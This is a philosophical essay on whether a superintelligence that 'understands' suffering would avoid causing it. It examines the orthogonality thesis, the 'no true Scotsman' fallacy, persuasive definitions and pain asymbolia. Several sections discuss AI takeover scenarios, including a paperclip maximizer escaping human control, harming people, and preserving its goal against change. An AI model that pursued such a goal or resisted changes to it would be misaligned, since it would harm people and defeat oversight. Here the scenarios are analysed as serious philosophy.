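Another objection concerns Yudkowsky's formula, which has separate terms for what the agent knows, P, and what it wants, N. Because the terms are separate, learning more never changes what the agent wants. But Pearce and McDowell deny that a mind with full understanding could be divided this way. The formula assumes the division, so it can't show that they are wrong.

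Armstrong admits that the orthogonality thesis is trivially true of an agent built with a separate, replaceable goal. *General purpose intelligence*, an earlier draft of the paper, describes the goal in such an agent as "packaged neatly and separately from the intelligence module". In both versions, Armstrong acknowledges that humans and neural networks are not built this way. A boy who looks after a sick dog may learn what it needs and come to love it in the same week, and nobody could sort the changes in his brain into new knowledge and new desires.

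The objection is weaker than it looks, because the thesis requires only that *some* possible agent combines great intelligence with a goal like making paperclips, even if other minds work differently. Such an agent is easy to specify if we assume unlimited computing power. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter described a theoretical agent, AIXI, that pursues any reward signal its designer chooses. No computer could carry out AIXI's calculations, however, so an opponent can still hold that every intelligent agent that could actually exist would have to mix its knowledge with its goals.

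Armstrong thinks this would be an extraordinary thing to believe about paperclips, because it would mean that a whole society, with a million years to work and every incentive to succeed, could never build an efficient paperclip maximizer. He also asks us to imagine connecting an *oracle*, a superintelligent machine that only answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action, to a much less intelligent machine whose goal is to make paperclips. The second machine uses the oracle to find the plan that would produce the most paperclips, then carries it out. Together they make up a superintelligent paperclip maximizer. To avoid this conclusion, an opponent has to say that nobody could build the oracle.

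The oracle example also separates knowledge from goals, but in a familiar way. A toxicology textbook is as accurate for a poisoner as for a doctor, and accountants give sound advice to clients whose plans they know nothing about. It would be surprising if, past some level of accuracy, forecasts could no longer be given to someone with bad aims. Armstrong's argument is therefore convincing about *predictive* understanding. But McDowell could accept that the two machines would work exactly as Armstrong describes and still deny that either understood that the plan was cruel. To carry it out, they would need to know only how people would respond to it.

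## When "no true Scotsman" is a fair objection

If McDowell says that neither machine understands cruelty, a critic can accuse him of making a "no true Scotsman" move by redefining "understand" so that nothing indifferent to suffering could qualify. This charge is sometimes fair, and the best way to learn when is to look at everyday cases, because most people already know what to think about them.

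### Flew's Scotsman

The British philosopher Antony Flew gave the move its name. His example in *God & Philosophy* (1966) was the claim that no Scotsman puts sugar on his porridge. When someone points to Scotsmen who do, the speaker replies that they aren't *true* Scotsmen. Flew called the new claim an "impotent tautology" because it is true by definition, so no fact about what Scotsmen eat could count against it.

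Flew's better-known version is in *Thinking About Thinking* (1975). A Scottish chauvinist reads in his Sunday paper about a sex maniac in Sidcup, England, and declares that no Scot would do such a thing. The next Sunday he reads about even worse crimes by a Mr Angus McSporran of Aberdeen. Flew thinks he ought to withdraw his claim, or perhaps retreat to a weaker one about most Scots. Instead he says that no *true* Scotsman would do such a thing. This sounds like the same claim, but he now refuses to count as a Scotsman anyone who commits such crimes.

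The Fallacy Files' *The No-True-Scotsman Fallacy* uses swans to explain what someone loses by redefining a term to protect a claim. "All swans are white" is false, because Australia has black swans, but people can use it to predict the color of the next swan they see. If someone then excludes black swans by definition, "all true swans are white" means only that all white swans are white. This is irrefutable but useless for predicting a swan's color, because people would have to check the color before deciding whether the bird was a true swan.

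The same problem arises in more serious cases. The "Big Book" of Alcoholics Anonymous says that "no real alcoholic ever recovers control" of his drinking. Suppose a man who has lost two jobs through drink later limits himself to one glass of wine on Sundays. If that shows he was never a real alcoholic, then, as the Fallacy Files points out, nobody can be sure that a problem drinker is an alcoholic until he is dead. The claim is then no use as a warning to a man deciding whether to risk the glass of wine, because he doesn't know whether it applies to him. If a doctor found some sign, such as severe withdrawal symptoms, that identified real alcoholics in advance, the claim could be tested and might turn out to be false.

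### Whales and lungfish

An argument isn't fallacious just because it uses the words "not a true". In *Dissolving Scotsmen*, a short piece on the fallacy, Alice says that all Scotsmen are UK citizens, and Bob objects that Xi Jinping is a Scotsman but not a UK citizen. Alice answers that Xi is not a true Scotsman, and she is obviously right.

The philosophy blog Love of All Wisdom (2014) gives the example of someone who says that all fish breathe through gills rather than lungs. A friend objects that whales are fish and have lungs, and the speaker replies that whales aren't truly fish. This reply has the same form as the "no true Scotsman" reply, but it is correct, even though whales look like fish. Biologists classify whales as mammals because they suckle their young and descend from land mammals, and those reasons don't depend on the claim about gills.

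However, the speaker gives a bad reason for his correct conclusion. He says whales aren't fish *because* they breathe through lungs. Lungfish have lungs too, and some drown if they can't reach the surface, but biologists still classify them as fish. If the friend brought up lungfish and the speaker said they weren't true fish either, he would be doing what Flew's Scotsman did.

Love of All Wisdom argues that the fairness of the objection depends entirely on whether the speaker had his definition in mind beforehand. If the Scotsman always believed that a Scot was someone who lived up to a certain Scottish standard of conduct, McSporran was never a counterexample. We can dispute the definition, but we can't accuse the man of changing it.

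This is too generous to him. If being a Scot had always required decent conduct, his original claim would have been a tautology. He also couldn't have inferred anything about where the Sidcup maniac was born, though that inference was presumably what pleased him about the headline. And he would have misled anyone who took "Scot" in its usual sense.

### Telling a fair redefinition from an evasion

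These cases suggest four questions to ask when someone answers a counterexample with the word "true":

1. Did the speaker hold this criterion before the counterexample came up?
2. Is there any reason for the criterion apart from this case?
3. Does the criterion give the right answer in other cases?
4. Does the speaker still draw the original conclusion?

The timing of a redefinition is useful evidence, but it doesn't settle whether the objection is fair, since people often have good reasons to change a definition. In *Persuasive Definition*, Aberdein (1997) gives the example of astronomers who had defined a planet as something that goes around the Earth. When they accepted that the planets go around the Sun, they had to change the definition, but they could show that they were still talking about the same things by pointing at them. Aberdein instead asks speakers to make it clear that they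 are using a word in a new way, and to explain why the new meaning belongs to that word and not to a new one. Flew's Scotsman would find it hard to give that explanation. If by "true Scotsman" he just means a decent person, he could say "decent person", but that would not give Scotland the credit he wants it to have.

An old criterion can also be a bad one. *When Meaning Becomes Controversial* (Pruś and Macagno, 2024) discusses Casey Martin, a professional golfer whose circulatory disorder made it hard for him to walk long distances. In 1997 he asked to use a cart in PGA Tour events. The Tour refused, arguing that walking was an integral part of golf. It already required players to walk, so it hadn't invented the criterion to keep Martin out. But many people use carts on their local course, and it would be odd to tell them that they weren't playing golf. The US Supreme Court ruled in Martin's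 favor in 2001. The Tour also argued that a cart would give him an unfair advantage, which was a better argument because it didn't depend on what golf really is.

Sometimes it isn't obvious whether someone has narrowed a claim honestly. In 2006 the columnist David Goldman accused political scientists of a no true Scotsman move. They had claimed that democracies never go to war with one another, and some of them restricted the claim to "mature" democracies when critics produced counterexamples. Whether this was an evasion depends on how they decide which democracies are mature. If they use a test such as free elections, a future war could still prove them wrong, but if they stop calling a country mature whenever it invades another democracy, no war could. In their favor, some of them also held that *emerging* democracies start wars more often than dictatorships do, which doesn't follow from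 any definition of "mature".

Even a good redefinition may not support the original conclusion. Suppose a hospital manager says that no nurse would steal from a patient, so the wards don't need lockers. When a nurse steals a watch, he says that no true nurse would have done it. He may have held this idea of nursing for years, and most nurses may share it. But the hospital hires people for their qualifications, and some of them may not be true nurses in his sense, so the patients still need lockers. Palomar College's *No True Scotsman* compares the fallacy to equivocation, in which a word changes its meaning during an argument. If the manager still refuses to buy lockers, he is using "nurse" to mean a true nurse when he defends his claim and anyone employed as a nurse when he applies it.

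### Anderson's defense of the move

Robert Ian Anderson (2017) thinks people are too quick to see this fallacy, especially in arguments about religion. They assume that a word like "Christian" has a strict condition that each person either meets or doesn't. Anderson prefers a prototype theory, on which people classify things by how closely they resemble an ideal example. Suppose a woman hears that her church's treasurer has stolen money from the church, and she says no true Christian would do that. On Anderson's view, she may only be clarifying what she meant by "Christian". He also thinks much depends on the conversation, including whether people were already discussing how to classify someone.

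This is a fair account of the woman if she was talking about what Christianity requires of people. It doesn't help Flew's Scotsman, who was guessing where a criminal came from when he read the headline, not describing an ideal Scot. The next week's paper showed that such guesses could be wrong.

People can also use "true" to criticize their own group. Love of All Wisdom quotes the Dhammapada, a collection of Buddhist verses, which criticizes brahmins who thought their birth made them superior. According to the verses, a person becomes a brahmin through truth and love for all life, not through birth or matted hair. This changes the usual meaning of "brahmin", but openly and for a reason. The new meaning doesn't protect any claim about people born into the caste, and it is awkward for anyone who is proud of being a brahmin, whereas Flew's Scotsman uses "true" to spare his countrymen embarrassment.

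### Persuasive definitions

The Dhammapada redefines "brahmin" so that the respect attached to the word goes to different people. In 1938 the American philosopher Charles Stevenson called this kind of redefinition a *persuasive definition*. It changes what a word describes but keeps its emotional force, to change people's attitudes.

In Stevenson's example, two people discuss a friend. One says that the friend lacks culture because he has little formal education, speaks roughly and makes only obvious literary references. The other replies that the friend is imaginative, sensitive and original, and so has deeper culture than many better-educated people. Both speakers admire culture. The second could have said that culture isn't everything, but he redefines the word so that this admiration extends to his friend.

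The second speaker may seem to be cheating, because he has chosen a definition to fit one man. ICAR's *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition* argues that the first speaker also uses a definition to get the result he wants, and that this goes unnoticed only because his definition is traditional. The broader meaning of "culture" has since become common enough for dictionaries to list it. Stevenson himself accepted that a persuasive definition can be legitimate.

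Some redefinitions plainly aren't legitimate. Aberdein quotes a passage from Aldous Huxley's novel *Eyeless in Gaza* that mocks brewers for praising "true temperance", by which they mean a bottle of claret with every meal and three double whiskies after dinner. He contrasts it with a remark attributed to Gandhi, which defines victory as an outcome that leaves the defeated side without hatred for the victor. Both definitions are surprising, but the brewers' keeps only the good reputation of temperance, while Gandhi's keeps something of what people want from a victory, since an enemy who still hates the winner may fight again.

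Persuasive definitions can transfer blame as well as praise. Pruś and Macagno criticize UEFA, the governing body of European football, for defining racism as a belief in the superiority of a particular race, religion or ethnic group. They object that religious discrimination already has a name, and that UEFA gave no reason for calling it racism. They also worry that officials could use the definition to punish a player for crossing himself on the pitch. That seems unlikely, but their other objections are good. Someone can think religious discrimination is as bad as racism without thinking it is a form of racism.

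### True scientists and true artists

Stevenson's speakers disagree about what "culture" means, but with some words the same person seems to use two standards at once. In 2013 Joshua Knobe, Sandeep Prasada and George Newman published five experiments on what they called *dual character concepts*. They argued that people can count someone as a scientist because of what she does, such as running experiments and writing papers, or because she is committed to finding things out. Usually a person meets both standards or neither, but some people meet only one.

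Phillips and Plunkett (2023), in *Are there really any dual-character concepts?*, describe one of the experiments. Participants read about George, who runs studies and analyzes data for a company but has no interest in getting the right answers. They then rated two statements on a seven-point scale: that there is a sense in which George is a scientist, and that, when you think about what it really means to be a scientist, he is not truly one. Other participants rated similar statements about other characters.

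For ten words like "scientist", the average ratings of both statements were slightly above the midpoint. For most other jobs, such as "pharmacist", participants accepted the first statement and rejected the second. One example was Laura, a pharmacist who fills prescriptions competently but cares only about her pay. For natural kinds, participants rejected the first statement and accepted the second. They said, for example, that a zoo animal with stripes but a donkey's DNA was not truly a zebra.

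*Dual character concepts in social cognition* (Del Pinal and Reuter, 2016) gives an example which suggests that "true" doesn't just mean "very good". John gives his two children everything they need, but only because being a good father helps his political career. When his career collapses, he abandons them. His childless brother Mark takes them in and works hard to support them, though he sometimes can't afford what they need. Many people would say that Mark is a true father, although he isn't their father in the ordinary sense. A very good athlete, by contrast, is still an athlete in the ordinary sense.

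Del Pinal and Reuter also asked 257 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how natural it sounded to call someone a "true" member of some profession. Seven jobs that Knobe and his colleagues had classified as dual character concepts, such as artist and teacher, averaged 5.52. Eleven others, such as cashier and welder, averaged 4.71. The difference is real, but the ratings for individual jobs ran smoothly from one group into the other. In a further experiment with 899 people, some read that a man was very skilled at his job and others that he was completely devoted to it. Del Pinal and Reuter conclude that commitment matters more than skill to whether people call someone a true artist or a true scientist.

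If people already have two standards for being a scientist, someone who says that George isn't a true scientist isn't necessarily inventing a new one. But Phillips and Plunkett doubt that words like "scientist" express a special kind of concept. They repeated the original tests and got the same averages, but responses differed greatly from word to word. Participants mostly denied that some characters in the stories were comedians or mentors, and mostly agreed that others were artists or criminals. An average near the middle therefore doesn't show that people usually accept both statements.

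Phillips and Plunkett also found the supposedly distinctive pattern with ordinary terms such as "table of contents", which hardly anyone would say stands for an ideal to which people devote their lives. In one of their stories, Laura translates a book from Chinese, which she reads badly, and writes a table of contents with the wrong titles and page numbers. A hundred people read a selection of such stories and rated their agreement from 0 to 100. On average, they gave 55 to the statement that there was a sense in which the term applied and 62 to the statement that it did not truly apply.

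Another of their experiments is the most relevant to Flew's Scotsman. It used the original story about Greg, who sells paintings to museums and galleries but cares only about money and follows whatever is in fashion. Some participants read that a group of artists in a café were gossiping about whether Greg counted as an artist. Others read that a firm of tax lawyers needed to know whether he was an artist so it could decide who should handle his case. The experiment made the same comparison with nine other words. Average agreement that the word applied was 54 out of 100 in settings like the café and 59 in settings like the law firm. Average agreement that it didn't apply was 49 in the first kind of setting and 42 in the second.

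The shift is modest, but in the direction Phillips and Plunkett expected. They think people apply a word according to what matters in the conversation, which would explain the results without a special kind of concept. Keiser's *Dual Character Concept Terms* argues instead that such words have two meanings, and that French and Spanish speakers mark the difference. On any of these accounts, it can be sensible to say that Greg isn't a true artist, and in the café it is a good point to make. But if one of the lawyers makes it, Greg's file should still go to the colleague who knows the tax rules for artists.

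## What "true understanding" settles and what it leaves open

The disputes over Greg and over Flew's Scotsman have the same structure as a 2013 dispute on LessWrong. Pearce had said that anyone who understood torture would be disturbed by it, and that a paperclip maximizer that discovered pleasure and pain would surely revise its goal. The commenter Shminux offered psychopaths as a counterexample, on the view that they understand suffering but don't care about it. Psychopaths can be better than most people at telling what others feel, and they use this skill to manipulate their victims.

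Pearce answered that psychopaths have "a profound cognitive deficit". Everyone feels like the center of the universe. Most people realize, at least sometimes, that this is an illusion, but Pearce thinks the psychopath never does and is therefore deluded about the world. Shminux replied that psychopaths may understand this perfectly well and put themselves first anyway. Shminux complained that Pearce was explaining the counterexample away by "reducing the reference class of intelligences" until it no longer counted. Flew made the same complaint, though Shminux doesn't mention Scotsmen in that comment.

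The complaint is only partly fair. Pearce had already described the inability to take another's point of view as an intellectual failure in 2012, so he didn't invent his criterion to deal with psychopaths. He also had a reason for it unrelated to them. He said that someone without empathy will never know what it is like to be another person, just as someone who can't echolocate will never know what it is like to be a bat.

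Pearce's criterion works less well when we apply it to other people. A retired boxer who knows exactly how a broken nose feels may still break his neighbor's over a parking space. Pearce could say that the boxer would understand only if he felt his neighbor's pain as it happened, but by that standard hardly anyone has ever understood anyone else. He came close to accepting this, since he suspected that by posthuman standards all humans are "quasi-psychopaths". In his view, psychopaths have a more severe form of a common condition. Researchers could test that, provided they don't count a person's indifference as proof of misunderstanding. Pearce supported his view with a psychiatric manual that described the condition as "disregard for, and violation of, the rights of others", but that describes how people behave and doesn't establish what they understand.

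If only a mind capable of empathy can understand suffering, a maximizer without empathy will never make the discovery that was supposed to change its goal. Pearce accepted that such a machine could be dangerous, but he maintained that sociable minds would understand it better than it understood them. Another commenter replied with a story about a village where everyone makes paperclips by hand and the maximizer is the psychotherapist. It is bad with machinery, but it gives such good advice about people's personal problems that they make paperclips in return. It would be odd to tell these villagers that their therapist doesn't understand people, though it may well lack the kind of understanding Pearce has in mind.

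### One sentence, several claims

The sentence "No superintelligence that understands suffering would cause it" makes a different claim for each meaning of "understands". Here, "cause it" means causing suffering for the sake of paperclips, not as a dentist does. Being moved by suffering needs two rows, because a motive can be present even when other motives outweigh it.

| Sense of "understands suffering" | What the sentence claims | Status |
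|---|---|---|
| Predictive | No superintelligence that can accurately predict and influence suffering would cause it | Empirical, and probably false |
| Experiential | No superintelligence that knows what suffering is like would cause it | Disputed, and partly empirical |
| Evaluative | No superintelligence that grasps that suffering is bad, and why, would cause it | Disputed |
| Being moved, at least a little | No superintelligence with some motivation against causing suffering would cause it | Empirical, and false of humans |
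| Being moved more than by anything else | No superintelligence that wants above all to avoid causing suffering would knowingly cause it | True by definition, or very nearly |

Competent torturers show that predictive understanding doesn't stop people. They aren't superintelligent, but nobody has explained why better forecasts would make the difference.

The experiential version is harder to judge. Yudkowsky thought it quite likely that the maximizer's model of a person in pain would itself suffer, but this suffering need not affect the maximizer's plans. One commenter added that the maximizer might know that causing suffering is wrong, but that this knowledge would no more change its behavior than painting "suffering is wrong" on a rock would make the rock swerve around someone's head. The comparison assumes that experience and moral knowledge can have no effect on behavior, which Pearce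 denies.

The evaluative version depends on whether internalism is true and whether the motivation that comes with a moral judgement is strong enough to override competing motives. A little motivation isn't enough, since people who hate hurting others do it for money every day. Only the last version has no counterexamples, but it gives no information about which machines will want above all to avoid causing suffering.

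We can now see what goes wrong in a tempting argument:

1. A superintelligence would understand suffering.
2. Nothing that understands suffering would cause it for the sake of paperclips.
3. So no superintelligence would cause suffering for the sake of paperclips.

Great intelligence guarantees the first premise only if "understand" means predictive understanding, while the second premise is certain only if "understand" includes an overriding motive. The same change of meaning would let someone argue that expert mountaineers stay at home, because experts appreciate the danger of avalanches, in the sense that they can estimate it, and nobody who *really* appreciated the danger would go.

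Pearce can avoid the equivocation by using the experiential sense throughout. He then has to show that great intelligence would bring felt knowledge of other minds, and that this knowledge would outweigh whatever else the agent wanted. His term "full-spectrum superintelligence" covers only minds that have such knowledge, so the opening premise is true of them by definition. But the conclusion then applies only to those minds and gives people no reassurance about any other kind.

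### The same charge against the other side

People who define intelligence as skill at reaching goals have also chosen a definition. In the 2013 discussion, the commenter whowhowho said that philosophers had used "rational" more broadly for centuries, and that LessWrong's usage was the new one. Defining rationality as unrelated to morality could not refute the philosophers who had argued that the two are connected. Another participant answered that whowhowho was disagreeing only about the word. But if that is right, the instrumental definition can't settle anything about morality either.

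Whowhowho also argued that narrow rationality grows into the wider kind. To get better at making paperclips, the maximizer has to investigate everything, including what pain is like, because it can't tell in advance which knowledge will help. It may not be able to learn what pain is like without empathy. It also has to improve its thinking, which means correcting its biases and preferring objective standards to subjective ones. Eventually it may notice that its attachment to paperclips is subjective and that there are better things to do.

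Other commenters made the same points as Bostrom and Yudkowsky, that the maximizer would judge any new goal by how many paperclips it would lead to, and that it could predict how people react to pain without feeling any. They added that it could avoid learning anything that threatened its goal, just as Gandhi would refuse to read a book of magic that might help him do more good but would probably turn him evil.

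Whowhowho made the good point that Gandhi knows what the book does, but the maximizer doesn't know beforehand what it will learn, and it would never improve if it refused to learn anything. Another commenter suggested that the maximizer could first study how to keep goals stable, then build a successor whose goal no discovery could alter. Nobody in the discussion showed whether this was possible.

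whowhowho may be right that learning could change an agent's goals unpredictably. But an unpredictable change is as likely to make a paperclip maximizer want staples as to make it kind. Only the step about objectivity would push the maximizer toward morality, and that step has the same gap as Pearce's argument about Jane and the cow. An agent can correct every bias in its picture of the world without learning whose preferences it should act on.

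The philosophers Müller and Cannon accuse people who worry about paperclip maximizers of using "intelligence" in two different senses. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) sets out the argument they criticize. Its two premises are the orthogonality thesis and the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. They argue that the premise about control concerns *general* intelligence, which means being at least as good as people at everything that matters, including ethical reasoning, while the orthogonality thesis concerns only *instrumental* intelligence. They think a machine that surpassed us in ethical reasoning would see that it shouldn't kill everyone for paperclips.

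Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, because a machine that is good enough at reaching its goals can defeat anyone who stands in its way. That seems right, and it answers the charge of equivocation. Müller and Cannon also ask why a machine built to win at Go could realize that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that killing all humans is bad. Häggström answers that it could consider both thoughts, but whether it would accept them depends on whether they are true, since intelligence also keeps an agent from believing falsehoods. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the killing isn't bad. If "bad" means "increases suffering", the machine can agree that the killing is bad and still do it, because it cares only about Go. Häggström accepts that his reply doesn't rule out a third possibility, that "bad" refers to something objective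 that would matter to any agent.

Häggström also once made a move much like the "no true Scotsman" one. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a supremely intelligent paperclip maximizer couldn't realize that preserving ecosystems was a worthier goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have been a paperclip maximizer, because its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later conceded that there was "a bit of circularity" in this. His definition is an ordinary one that he didn't invent to answer Lindenfors, but it doesn't show that anyone could build a machine that fits it.

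### Banning the word

If both sides are free to define their terms, they may have nothing left to disagree about. Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* describes a way to find out, starting with an example from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. People who disagree about whether he goes round the squirrel can stop arguing once they see that "go round" has two meanings. It can mean passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, which the man does, or being in front of it, then on its right, then behind it, then on its left, which he doesn't.

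Many disputed words are harder to define than "go round", so Chalmers suggests banning the word instead. The parties then look for a part of the original dispute that they can state without the word and still disagree about. If they find one, the dispute wasn't only about language, and if they can't, it probably was. If the dispute is about what X is, they can also replace X with two new words, X₁ and X₂, one for each definition, and ask whether they disagree about anything involving either.

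If Pearce and Yudkowsky stopped using the words "understand", "know", "intelligent" and "rational", much of their disagreement would disappear. They agree that a machine without feelings could predict people and defeat them, and that it would never have felt what its victims feel. But they would still disagree about what would happen if a mind felt its victims' agony. Pearce thinks the feeling would have to change what the mind wanted, while Yudkowsky thinks that would depend on how the mind worked. Evidence about how pain affects people could bear on this disagreement, since it isn't about the meaning of a word.

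Parfit and Hume's followers also disagree about whether a stranger's agony gives everyone a reason to prevent it, whatever they want. This disagreement is harder to restate in other words. If we ban "reason", people will say "ought", and if we ban "ought", they will say "should" or "good", until they run out of words. Chalmers calls this *vocabulary exhaustion*. In a language whose only moral word was "good", people might be unable to state their moral disagreements without it, but the disagreements could still be real. He thinks such cases are rare and arise only for especially basic concepts. If having a reason is one of those concepts, the two sides may really disagree even though they can't say how in other terms. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* also points out that accusing philosophers of merely quibbling over words carries a heavy burden of proof, because they usually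 state their views with care.

Chalmers thinks that once people agree about everything else, little depends on which of these things is *really* understanding, unless they are interested in language itself. Asking what we want the word for is more useful. An engineer deciding whether a machine should run a power station needs to know how accurate its forecasts are and what its goals are. A widow choosing someone to talk to may care much more whether that person has also lost someone. The engineer and the widow can each get what they need without agreeing on a definition.

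### Arguing about what a word should mean

Chalmers accepts that words sometimes matter. If a community decides that an interrogation method counts as torture, people may come to see the method very differently. *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2013) takes this kind of dispute seriously, and begins with Hare's story of a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals. Both he and the cannibals use "good" as a general term of praise, but they praise different people and actions. They seem to disagree, and philosophers have often inferred from such cases that both sides must mean the same thing by "good".

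Plunkett and Sundell reject the inference because people can disagree about what a word *should* mean. They call this kind of argument a *metalinguistic negotiation*. Plunkett, Sterken and Sundell explain in *Generics and Metalinguistic Negotiation* that speakers in these negotiations argue implicitly about how people should use a word, though they could do so openly. Two sports fans might agree on every fact about a racehorse and still argue over whether it is an athlete. They may really be arguing about whether to honor it alongside human champions.

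This plausibly explains part of the quarrel between Pearce and his critics. "Superintelligence" sounds like praise, and people who use it for whatever is best at getting its way may start to admire that ability. Pearce wants to keep the word for minds that can also take up other points of view, so he is partly proposing what kind of minds people should hope for. Yudkowsky's narrower usage also has a practical purpose, which is to draw attention to what a machine could do to people, whether or not anyone would admire the machine.

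Marques argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that negotiating over how to use a word is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Two doctors might argue over what counts as "urgent" on a form without disagreeing about how to treat any patient. Two politicians might mean the same thing by "cruel" but disagree about whether a cruel policy is worth it. Likewise, Pearce and Yudkowsky could agree to say that only caring minds understand suffering and still disagree about whether feeling a victim's agony must change what an agent wants. The maximizer would have no stake in the definition, and would admit that it didn't understand suffering if that got it more wire.

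### Withholding the name "moral judgement"

Some arguments for a moral superintelligence contain no mention of understanding. In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2018) considers four possible challenges to the view that a superintelligence could have almost any goal. One is moral realism, in the form of the three-step argument from moral facts to a moral superintelligence. In 2021 he named the combination of views this argument requires the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is skeptical of that combination, but he doesn't think anyone can rule it out.

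Häggström's version assumes that moral knowledge would compel the agent to act, not just give it some motivation. Even if it did, people might not be safe. Häggström mentions a possibility Bostrom had discussed, that the true morality requires as much pleasure as possible. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so a perfectly moral machine might use our atoms to make something that feels more of it.

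A recent version of the argument depends heavily on what "genuine" means. According to *Against Coercion* (2026), if moral realism is true and a future AI is a "genuine moral agent", it will adopt the objective values whether or not its designers want it to. But the paper observes that humans are moral agents who can break moral laws. If a genuine moral agent can still do wrong, being one doesn't guarantee that the AI will behave well. If "genuine" rules out wrongdoing, the conclusion follows, but only by definition, and we would have to see how a machine behaved before we could call it a genuine moral agent.

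Dung makes a similar objection to Häggström's argument. Strict internalists don't usually deny that an amoralist could be a professor of ethics who writes excellent papers about cruelty, but they deny that her conclusions are genuine moral judgements, perhaps because she is using moral words in Hare's "inverted commas" sense. Dung concludes that internalism is a claim about what to call a moral judgement, not a prediction about what moral judgements will cause. A superintelligence could tell us that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Dung finds it "not comforting" that strict internalism would imply only that the superintelligence had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

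The reply works against internalism as a claim about the concept of moral judgement. McDowell holds a different view, that an unmoved person has failed to see something. If he is right, the professor lacks more than a name for her conclusions. But Dung can answer that what she lacks doesn't depend on cleverness, so a cleverer machine might lack it too.

A defender of the argument could say that a machine that makes no genuine moral judgements doesn't surpass humans in every domain, and so isn't a superintelligence. That would be correct by some definitions, but it wouldn't rule out a machine that surpassed humans at everything else and planned to turn them into paperclips. To rule out such a machine, Dung says, someone would have to show that an agent can't have, or can't learn, certain problem-solving abilities unless it has particular final goals. That is a claim about how minds work and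 learn, so a definition can't establish it.

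## Whether pain can be understood without being felt or minded

Pearce thinks that nobody could feel a victim's agony and stay indifferent. A commenter in the 2013 discussion separated two questions. One is whether someone could feel agony in full and not want it to stop. The other is whether a mind could completely represent somebody else's agony without feeling it.

Pearce has to deny that pain can be understood without being felt or minded. If a mind can represent agony completely without feeling it, the paperclip maximizer could know everything about its victims' pain and never have the experience that Pearce expects to change it. If a mind can feel agony without minding it, the maximizer could find out exactly what agony is like and still go on with its plan.

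### Pain that doesn't bother the person in pain

David Lewis imagined a man who feels pain just as other people do, but whose pain has none of the usual causes and effects. Exercise on an empty stomach causes it, it turns his thoughts to mathematics, and he has no desire to get rid of it. Lewis called this *mad pain*. Some philosophers deny that such a state would be pain, because they define pain by its causes and effects. Lewis thought the madman was in pain, because he was in the state that makes most human beings groan and pull away. On this view, as with communal internalism, whether he is in pain depends on what the rest of his kind are like.

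The nearest thing to mad pain in the medical literature is *pain asymbolia*, a rare result of brain damage that Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel first described in 1928. *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain* (Griffith and Kind, 2023) quotes their report of a patient who laughed during a painful test on the palm, said "oh hurts, that hurts," and held the hand out for more. In 1937, another patient said that a test hurt a bit but that it was nothing.

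Marcelo Berthier and colleagues made the most careful study in 1988, with six patients who were alert, cooperative and free of dementia. The researchers pricked and pinched them, squeezed their calves and bent their joints too far. None of the patients winced or complained, and some laughed, although their heart rate and sweating increased as other people's do. When three of them were tested with electric current, they first called it painful at 5.1 milliamps on average, compared with 3.9 for five healthy people. But the gap between the first painful level and the first intolerable one was over 600% greater for the patients than for the healthy people.

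These patients are indifferent to more than pain. *Pains that Don't Hurt* (Bain, 2014) reports that they didn't react when investigators came at them with hammers and knives, and that most ignored spoken warnings. Some put their fingers into flames. One man recognized the horn of an oncoming truck but did nothing, and it almost ran him over.

The philosopher Nikola Grahek thought that patients with pain asymbolia feel pain without its unpleasantness. Bain compares this to a security system that detects an intruder but doesn't sound the alarm. Klein argues instead, in *What pain asymbolia really shows*, that these patients have lost a general capacity to care about their bodily integrity, which Bain compares to an alarm that sounds but nobody responds to.

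Bain thinks that neither reading fully explains the patients' behavior. If they lack only the unpleasantness of pain, it is hard to see why one of them would ignore a truck, since people who have never felt pain still try to avoid injury. If their pain is as unpleasant as ever but they don't care about their bodies, it is hard to see why they deny that it's unpleasant, or why they don't wince.

Bain's own reading combines the two. He thinks that to have an unpleasant pain is to experience damage to one's body *as bad*, and that damage can seem bad in this way only to someone who cares about her body. Similarly, if two people watch a rock fall toward a vase, only the one who cares about the vase will be afraid for it. On his account, the patients have stopped caring about their bodies, so the damage doesn't seem bad to them, the pain isn't unpleasant, and they don't pull away.

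### What asymbolia would mean for the badness of pain

If Grahek is right, the sensation of pain alone isn't bad, because the patients have it and don't find it unpleasant. Conscious Entities, a blog about the philosophy of mind, describes a similar argument by the philosopher Sascha Fink, who concludes that pain is not necessarily bad in itself. Pearce can accept that conclusion, because his claim is about agony, which Grahek's patients don't feel.

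Klein's reading, as Bain presents it, is much worse for Pearce, because it implies that someone can have a pain as unpleasant as anyone else's and not be moved by it at all. Griffith and Kind describe a later version of Klein's view that is less of a problem for Pearce. In it, pain is a command from the body, such as a command to keep weight off an ankle, and suffering is a further reaction to that command. A patient with asymbolia is then like someone who hears a policeman shout "Stop!" and doesn't realize the policeman is shouting at him.

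Bain's reading partly supports Pearce, because Bain thinks that an unpleasant pain always brings some motivation to limit the damage, even if other motives outweigh it. But on Bain's account, a mind must already care about its body for damage to feel bad. Suppose an engineer gives the maximizer sensors that detect damage to its casing and send signals like those a burned hand sends to the brain. If the maximizer doesn't care about its casing, the signals won't feel bad. Pearce expected agony to make the maximizer care, but if Bain is right, it couldn't feel agony unless it already cared about its body.

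Bain's theory also has difficulty explaining why pain itself is bad. If pain is an experience that presents damage as bad, then the damage would seem to be the bad thing. But people still want painkillers, which do nothing about the damage. In *Why Take Painkillers?*, Bain (2017) answers critics who think his theory can't explain this, and argues that the unpleasantness of pain is bad in itself and not only because of its effects.

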